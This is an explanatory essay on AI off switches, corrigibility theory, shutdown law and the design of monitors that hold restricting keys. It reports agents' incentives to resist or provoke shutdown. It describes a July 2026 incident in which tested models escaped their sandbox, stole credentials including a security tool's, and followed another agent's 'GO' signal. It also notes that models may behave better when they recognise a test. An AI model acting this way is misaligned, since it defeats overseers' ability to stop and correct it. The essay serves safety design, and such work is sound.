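An agent that is certain it is right sees nothing to gain by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, and it expects to lose if there is any chance that the person will stop it by mistake. This is true even if its certainty is misplaced, so an agent that is wrongly certain has the strongest incentive to bypass people in the cases where they most need the switch.

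If the engineer lets a bad release through, the result is no worse than if the agent had acted without asking. Deferring is worse than acting only when the engineer wrongly stops a good release. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An agent that is 60% confident its action is good would still gain by deferring to people like them, provided they wrongly stopped fewer than about 9% of good actions. At 99% confidence, that limit falls to about one good action in 700.

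Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here *π* is the probability that she allows an action of a given value, *π′* is how quickly that probability rises with the value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss from being overruled if her decisions were unrelated to the action's value. If she presses the switch at random, *π′* is zero and only the loss remains. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch.

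Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that if designers try to solve the problem by making an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies, the agent becomes less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### When an agent can do better by not asking

The game assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main results need this assumption. In the table, an agent with 99% confidence gains only 0.1 by deferring to a person who never errs, so even a small loss from interrupting her would outweigh the benefit. Coding agents probably face this situation often, since most of their requests are harmless.

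The original model also covers only a few forms of belief and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends it to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. An operator would still have to estimate these statistics, which is hard for rare emergencies.

Garber and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows, but in practice an agent may have read thousands of files that the engineer has never seen. Their paper shows that the agent may then do better by sometimes acting without consulting her, even if she is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

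In their example, an agent helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is the older or the newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and neither can tell the other what they know. The payoffs for running the code are:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
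| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, her best policy is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. This is because older code works on version 1.0, where she would have said no, and does little damage on version 2.0.

Garber and colleagues show that two obvious remedies, giving the person more information and giving the agent less, can each make the agent defer less often. Allowing limited communication between them can have the same effect. If one side can tell the other everything it knows, the other can safely make the whole decision, but an agent can rarely do this when its evidence fills thousands of pages.

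An operator doesn't have to choose the option with the higher payoff. In the example, always asking lowers the average payoff by 0.75, and a company might willingly accept that loss to keep control of an agent whose goals it can't check. In the game, the agent wants what the person wants, but an operator needs the off switch mainly in case the agent doesn't.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already studied agents with the wrong goals. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with its creators' attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves these properties in any agents it creates. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

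- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Writing a goal that meets all five is surprisingly hard. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for finishing a release, and its designers also give it points for shutting down when someone presses the button. If they give it 4, it loses 6 points with each press, so it will give up some points to make a press less likely. If they give it 15, it gains by being shut down and might do something alarming so that people press the button. If they give it exactly 10, it has no reason to encourage or prevent a press.

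However, an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no particular reason to keep the button working. The designers would also have to adjust the reward whenever the agent's prospects changed. Soares and colleagues admit that their model assumes that a safe shutdown has already been defined, although defining one is difficult.

They considered adding penalties for interfering with the button, but expected a capable agent to look for ways to interfere that the penalties didn't cover. The written prohibitions in Hossain and Mahmud's experiment had similar gaps, even though the model wasn't trying to evade anything.

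Uncertainty about goals doesn't necessarily help either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging everyone. Learning which drug to use wouldn't correct its designers' mistake, which was to give it the wrong task. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot is trying to learn what the person really values.

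The paper concluded that no known proposal met all five requirements. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman later designed a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proved that it works in a large class of environments without hostile forces. Even so, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found that researchers had made little progress in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

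### Ranking the switch above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving the agent five separate scores, in order of importance:

1. Deference: it waits for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: it leaves the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells people is true.
4. Caution: it avoids irreversible effects.
5. Task reward: it does its job well.

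The agent maximises a weighted sum whose weights ensure that success at the task can never make up for a violation higher on the list. For a task worth between −10 and +10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 would satisfy Nayebi's conditions in the simplest case. An agent that acts without waiting loses 86 points because its deference score, which has a weight of 43, falls from +1 to −1. By his accounting, it can gain at most 85 points from truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so waiting always scores higher.

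Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy for such an agent is to wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible steps. If the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors. He extends the result to many rounds, and to agents that create new agents, provided these inherit the same five scores.

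The many-round theorem has a restrictive condition, because an agent that cares about the future might disobey now to earn more points later. To rule this out, Nayebi requires each of three safety margins to exceed

2Mγ/(1 − γ),

where *γ* is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now, and *M* is the first four weights plus the largest possible weighted task reward. The margin for caution is always smaller than the caution weight. That weight is less than a quarter of *M*, because three other weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if *γ* is below 1/9. An agent that gives tomorrow's outcome less than a ninth of the weight of today's wouldn't be much use for planning a release, so the theorem doesn't yet cover most agents that people would want to build.

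The proof that the agent does more good than harm also assumes a vigilant overseer, a condition taken from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). A vigilant overseer presses the switch whenever she should expect the action to turn out worse than a shutdown. Nayebi's agent asks for approval before every action, so approval fatigue could easily make the overseer less vigilant. Nayebi shows that without a vigilant overseer, the agent could remain perfectly corrigible and still do harm.

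He suggests measuring the scores with signals that language models can already supply, such as the probability that a model produces a stop signal. However, the main evidence for the design is mathematical and does not show whether training can produce a model that reliably maximises these scores. He also proves that no program can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever violate the rules. The proof uses the halting problem, as Harrison and colleagues' proof about permissions did. It is still feasible to check for violations within a limited number of steps.

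The ranking is sensible, and designers could adopt it without the theorems. An agent that values a working off switch slightly more than its job is probably safer than one with the opposite priorities. But a company can't easily verify what an agent values, while it can check whether the agent has permission to edit the stop program.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or serve as safety components in certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and the system must halt in a safe state.

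The system's *provider* develops it, and its *deployer* uses it. The provider builds in oversight measures or specifies measures for the deployer to set up. The article requires that a human can stop the system, but it doesn't specify which employee must hold the button. It doesn't rule out an automatic stop as well.

The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This applies separation of duties to the decision to act, so one person can prevent action by refusing to confirm. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong identification in these uses could do some of the most harm.

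Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The ticket company's deployment agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

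California considered giving the switch to the companies that develop the most powerful models. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled, so it didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

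Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he argued that regulation needed an empirical basis and that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, whatever the context. But in September 2026 he issued an executive order that asked experts to consider an off switch, though it didn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

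The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The recommendations are not law, and a power to order a shutdown is of little use unless someone at the company can carry it out.

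### One agent, several switches

Article 14 gives a stop function to the people who oversee a system, SB 1047 would have given one to the developer, and California's recommendations would let the state order a stop. These powers can coexist, because each holder can stop something different. If the ticket company's agent uses a model that its developer runs as an online service, the possibilities are roughly these:

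| Who acts | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The on-call engineer | The agent's process, tokens and known jobs | Copies and jobs she doesn't know about |
| The cloud provider | The company's servers and account | Copies on other companies' machines |
| The model's developer | The model's replies to the agent | Scripts and scheduled jobs that don't need the model |
| A government | Whatever it can order the others to stop | Anything outside its reach |

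The engineer should usually act first, because she knows what the agent was doing and can leave the site in a safe state. The cloud provider could also stop the agent, but might take the whole ticket site offline. The developer loses its switch if the company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. A self-sovereign agent with copies elsewhere could keep running after the engineer or the cloud provider switched it off.

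### How an off switch fails

An off switch can fail if it depends on the system it is meant to stop. If the company's stop button is on an administration page that runs on the same servers as the ticket site, an agent that breaks the servers also breaks the button. An engineer's stop command will also fail if it goes through the agent's own runtime and the runtime has frozen. The switch therefore needs its own login, network connection and machine, outside what Jarmak calls the failure domain. The company should also test the switch on a running agent, then check that the tokens no longer work and that nothing has restarted.

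A service can also become too important to stop. If the agent takes over refunds, customer messages and fraud checks, the staff who used to do that work may leave or forget how. The engineer can still switch the agent off, but she knows this would leave thousands of customers without service, so she may wait too long. A partial stop would make her decision easier. For example, she could remove the agent's access to production but let it continue answering questions. The company could also practise running without the agent for an hour each month to check whether people can still do its work.

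Whoever holds the switch can misuse it. An angry employee could stop ticket sales on the morning of a major concert, and a thief who gained access to the switch could threaten to do the same unless paid. A government could use emergency powers to shut down the AI system of a company it disliked.

Several people should each be able to stop the agent alone, because an emergency stop can't wait for them to agree. The switch should pause the agent without deleting its work, so that a mistaken stop only causes a delay, and it should record each use in a log that whoever used it can't change. Restarting the agent should take two people, so that one engineer can't restart a dangerous agent alone. The agent can also have a button to stop itself, but it shouldn't be able to disable anyone else's button or take part in the decision to restart.

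The most likely failure is that nobody is awake to use the switch. Okta's switch has no automatic trigger, so Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up alerts and a written procedure for their staff. At two in the morning, the engineer has to hear her phone, understand the alert, log in and decide whether the deletions are a fault or a planned clean-up. Even if she does this in five minutes, the customer records may already be gone. Her employer could shorten the delay by letting a program or a second AI system stop the agent before she wakes up.

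## When could an AI holding a key make oversight stronger?

If an engineer needs five minutes to stop an agent and a monitoring program needs one second, the company has a good reason to let the program do it. People have also argued that an AI system's power to refuse could restrain an abusive operator, and that AI systems may have interests of their own to protect. These arguments support different powers, and none supports giving an AI system every key.

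### Stopping faster than a person can

Five minutes would be quick compared with a recent real case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of some of its models when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

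OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and that staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the security tool. An automatic stop at 12:03 might have prevented that. But the alert concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and staff only later connected it to the tests, so a program would also have needed to identify what to stop.

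OpenAI has since set tighter limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is building software to end a test run when the people it pages don't answer. Its stated end goal, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

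The plan for unanswered pages is a modest form of delegation. The monitor raises an alarm, and the run ends when a timer expires unless somebody objects first. If a person is awake, they still make the decision. In November 2026, Anthropic added a similar option to Claude Code, a setting that denies a tool call instead of leaving it waiting for a permission prompt.

However, a faster switch would have fixed only part of the problem. An OpenAI team noticed agents posting on an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the board or its significance. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it has since studied the incident closely, so the estimate may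 be too optimistic. An automatic stop also needs its own credentials, and the agents' theft of the security tool's credentials suggests that an operator should keep such credentials well away from the monitored systems.

### Refusing a bad order

A faster stop helps when the people in charge mean well. Suppose instead that a manager at the ticket company wants a version of the site that charges customers a hidden fee. An engineer who has to release it can refuse or report him, but if an agent releases whatever he asks for, he can add the fee without anyone else's cooperation.

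The same concern applies to governments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, but that a small group with highly advanced AI might not need them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its models to have, tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required. It says Claude should refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison with corporate officers, whose duty to obey the law overrides their other duties.

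Anthropic's version applies only to what Claude itself helps with. Claude may decline to take part, but it must not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to prevent somebody else's bioweapons attack. A model can refuse without an oversight key by not writing the tool call, but it needs a key to veto a job, because a veto also stops other people and systems from doing it.

Critics worry about both powers. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could end civil disobedience, obstruct legal reform and give unprecedented power to whoever controls the agents. This is mainly an argument against vetoes and active enforcement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers built-in refusals that would persist through later generations of AI systems. It points out that these would suppress people's ability to change a system's goals, which many consider necessary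 for preventing accidents, and that the same technique could lock in bad principles.

The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude with human professionals. Society trusts professionals' discretion partly because they can lose their licence, their job or a lawsuit, and Claude can't. This is a serious objection to an AI veto, but it has less force against a refusal, because the manager can still do the job himself or ask a person to do it.

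For the same reason, a refusal is a weak check. An operator can switch to another model, and a determined operator may be able to retrain the model that refused. Other agents can also talk a model out of its refusal. During the July incident, one agent held back because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Still, a refusal slows misuse and may force the manager to involve another person, who could report him.

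*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) would instead give the veto to human institutions, through legally protected powers to block harmful transfers and deployments of technology. A company could combine the two approaches. The ticket company's agent would refuse the hidden fee and send the request to a compliance officer, who could block the release. Someone must be able to overrule the agent, because it will sometimes refuse a good release, but the manager shouldn't be able to do so on his own, since his order is in question.

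### Ending a conversation

Anthropic lets some of its models end some conversations, partly for the models' own sake. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the two models can do this in the company's consumer chat products when a user is persistently harmful or abusive. They should do so only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed or when the user asks them to, and not if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

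When Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A reporter tried to trigger this feature for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but the model kept chatting. The feature has since reached Claude Code, according to kuber.studio's *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse*.

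Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status (whether their interests matter for their own sake), but it wants to take simple precautions in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and apparent distress when users sought harmful content. It also tended to end harmful simulated conversations when it could. A model trained on human writing might behave this way without feeling anything, but letting it end such conversations inconveniences users so little that even a small chance that it can suffer seems enough to justify the feature.

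This power is a restricting key over the holder's own participation. It adds little to oversight, because a model pursuing the wrong goal has no obvious reason to end its own session. If a company carelessly extended the power to let an agent end any session, the agent might cut off an investigator's questions or abandon a half-finished change to a database.

Anthropic's case for precautions with little downside doesn't extend to giving the models power to prevent their own shutdown or retraining, even if they also have an interest in avoiding both, as some might argue. That power would be a releasing key, and it could be disastrous if the model had the wrong goals.

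### Why a wrong stop usually costs less

Suppose a monitor flags a release that is dangerous with probability *p*. Letting a dangerous release through costs *L*, and stopping a harmless one costs *C*. Stopping is the better choice if

pL > (1 − p)C,

which means that *p* is greater than C/(C + L). If a delayed release costs the ticket company $1,000 and losing its customer records costs $1 million, the threshold is about 0.1%. A stop would be worthwhile even if only two alarms in a thousand were real.

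By the same numbers, letting the release go ahead makes sense only if the holder is more than 99.9% sure that it is harmless. The two keys differ mainly in what a bad holder can do with them. If an AI system can only stop releases and stops every one, the company loses $1,000 each time and soon notices. If it can only approve releases and approves every one, the company may lose $1 million the first time.

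People can also limit the harm from a wrong stop by lifting it quickly, since the harm is roughly the loss per hour multiplied by the number of hours the stop lasts. Quickly reversing a wrong release may not help at all, because the agent may already have deleted the records or sent them to a stranger.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

This reasoning assumes that a short stop does little harm. If an AI system is adjusting patients' medication or balancing supply and demand on a power grid, stopping it by mistake might kill people within minutes. When *C* is as large as *L*, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 50%. In such cases, a monitor might still be able to block new changes while the equipment keeps its last safe settings, or to transfer control to a simpler backup system, but it shouldn't be able to turn everything off.

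Stopping something can also give an AI system more freedom. An AI monitor that revokes an engineer's login because it suspects the login was stolen may lock out the only person who can correct the monitor. An AI system also holds a releasing key if it can halt the program that writes the activity log or the reviewer that checks production releases.

False alarms are a more ordinary problem. The ticket company's agents take 300,000 actions a month, one of them dangerous. Suppose the monitor watching them is as accurate as auto mode's reviewer was in Anthropic's March 2026 tests. It would wrongly stop 0.4% of the harmless actions, or about 1,200 a month. At $1,000 each, those stops would cost $1.2 million, while an 83% chance of catching the dangerous action would save an expected $830,000. The engineers would probably switch the monitor off within a week, as others did with tedious approval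 prompts.

The company could reduce the cost by matching the response to the alarm. A doubtful action might wait a minute for a second check, and only a clear sign of mass deletion would stop the agent. If the average false alarm cost $50, the monthly cost would fall to $60,000. OpenAI is building tiered responses like this.

Attackers can cause false alarms deliberately. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls this an *authority-denial attack*. For example, an attacker could stop ticket sales without breaking into the site if a few suspicious-looking requests were enough to make the monitor shut it down.

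### Five conditions for delegating a restricting key

These failures suggest when an operator could reasonably let an AI system hold a restricting key:

1. **It cannot release anything.** The holder can't restart an agent, widen a permission or stop another safeguard.
2. **It expires.** The holder loses the key after, say, three months unless people decide to renew it.
3. **People can reverse its use.** They do so through a channel that the holder doesn't control, and the key can't affect their own access.
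4. **Another system logs its use.** People can then count the false alarms and notice if the holder ignores a certain kind of danger.
5. **It covers another system.** An agent that needs stopping may be the one least likely to stop itself.

The expiry date should normally apply to the AI's right to pause an agent, not to each pause. If a pause ended automatically after 30 minutes, the agent might go back to deleting records while the engineer slept, and the timer would in effect have acted as a releasing key. A pause should last until people end it, except where the pause itself does harm and the system needs a safe fallback.

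The monitor also must not be able to keep repeating a pause that people have reversed. If it can pause the agent again a second after people restart the agent, the monitor has a permanent veto. The company could require new evidence before the monitor acts again, and let people suspend the monitor's key.

The fifth condition allows an agent to stop itself, which is usually harmless, but a company shouldn't count this as oversight. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent technically meets the condition, but may share the agent's mistakes.

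### The deployment agent's keys

The deployment agent has to use a cloud token to do its work, but under the fifth condition it shouldn't be the one that restrains itself with any of its five keys. The company could give some of the restricting powers to a separate AI monitor:

| Key | What the monitor could do | What it should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud token | Suspend the agent's token | Issue, renew or widen tokens, or suspend an engineer's |
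| Permission file | Add a deny rule from a list that people have approved | Remove or edit any rule |
| Approval step | Refuse a release or hold it for a person | Approve a release |
| Activity log | Read the log and add its own entries | Pause, edit or delete the log |
| Off switch | Pause the agent and its helpers between steps | Restart them or disable anyone's stop button |

If the agent began deleting customer records at two in the morning, the monitor would suspend the token, pause the agent and page the engineer. She would still have to repair the damage, and two people would still have to approve the restart. If the alarm were false, the company would lose a few hours of overnight work.

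The approval step fits these conditions least well. A reviewer model that can only refuse meets them, but the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex can also approve actions, which releases the agent from a limit. A company may still choose to use these reviewers because they catch more dangerous commands than tired people do. That choice depends on measured error rates, because the argument that a wrong stop is easy to undo doesn't apply to a wrong approval.

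The monitor could order an extra backup before a risky change, provided it couldn't delete existing backups. Control over the log would give it no useful way to restrict the agent, because stopping the log makes the agent harder to watch.

### Letting authority rise and fall with evidence

A monitor that can only restrict leaves people with the work of restoring access. Some researchers have proposed automating part of this as well. In the design of Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a person sets a fixed ceiling *B* on what an agent may do. If the runtime proposes a set of permissions *P*′, the agent receives only

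P = P′ ∩ B,

the permissions that are in both sets. The runtime can reduce the agent's permissions at any time but needs specified evidence to expand them, and only a new grant from the person can change the ceiling. The person also lists the changes that the grant survives. If the agent gets a new model that isn't on the list, the runtime suspends the grant even if the agent's next action would have been within its limits.

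Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling, however it changes, if the reference monitor never underestimates an action's effects and permissions are attenuated whenever the agent delegates.

Shajari's design, from November 2026, focuses on the evidence, separating whether it is *valid* from whether it is *applicable*. A trading agent's test results from a calm market are still accurate during a crash, but they reveal much less about how the agent will trade. In Shajari's prototype, a person had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and under the current evidence and policy the agent could place real orders of up to $10,000. When the market moved outside the tested conditions, the agent could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, which needed human approval. It regained its authority when the market returned to those conditions.

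The prototype also gives each state of authority a number, called an *epoch*. In one test, the system approved an action in epoch 1 and then reduced the agent's authority, which started epoch 2. The system rejected the old approval before the action reached the simulated broker. This protects against an agent that collects approvals while its authority is high and uses them after that authority is reduced.

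The result depends on the policy as well as the evidence. Under a more tolerant policy, the same change in the market left the agent able to place real orders of up to $5,000. Somebody has to choose the policy, and Shajari keeps both the policy and the ceiling out of the agent's control.

At the ticket company, a model upgrade could automatically reduce the deployment agent to staging access, because the production tests covered only the old model. New tests could then restore production access. Reducing access meets the conditions for a restricting key, but restoring it is a release, and its safety depends on whoever certifies the tests.

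The agent shouldn't certify its own evidence. Zhang and Zhang show that if an agent can produce the evidence for an expansion itself, the only guaranteed limit is the ceiling. A tighter guarantee needs something the agent can't supply, such as an outside attestation, an evaluator someone else controls or a person's signature. Shajari likewise wants independently governed sources, such as protected logs, hidden tests and human reviewers, but says they need not belong to a separate organisation.

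His experiments don't show that such evidence would be trustworthy. He built both the system and the scenarios, and he supplied the changes in conditions directly, so he didn't test whether a monitor would notice them. He also didn't test forged or suppressed evidence. Even genuine evidence might mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

Each possible certifier has a weakness. The company's engineers want to ship their releases, and the model's developer wants to sell the model. Another AI system may share the agent's blind spots. An outside evaluator is more independent but may not know the company's systems well. The choice of test cases also matters, as the widely differing results for auto mode show.

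Whoever certifies the evidence effectively holds a releasing key for everything below the ceiling. The ticket company should therefore require two people to approve certification, as it does for a restart, and one of them should come from outside the team that wants the release. The agent's own test results could still count against it, because it has little to gain by faking a failure, which would only delay the release.
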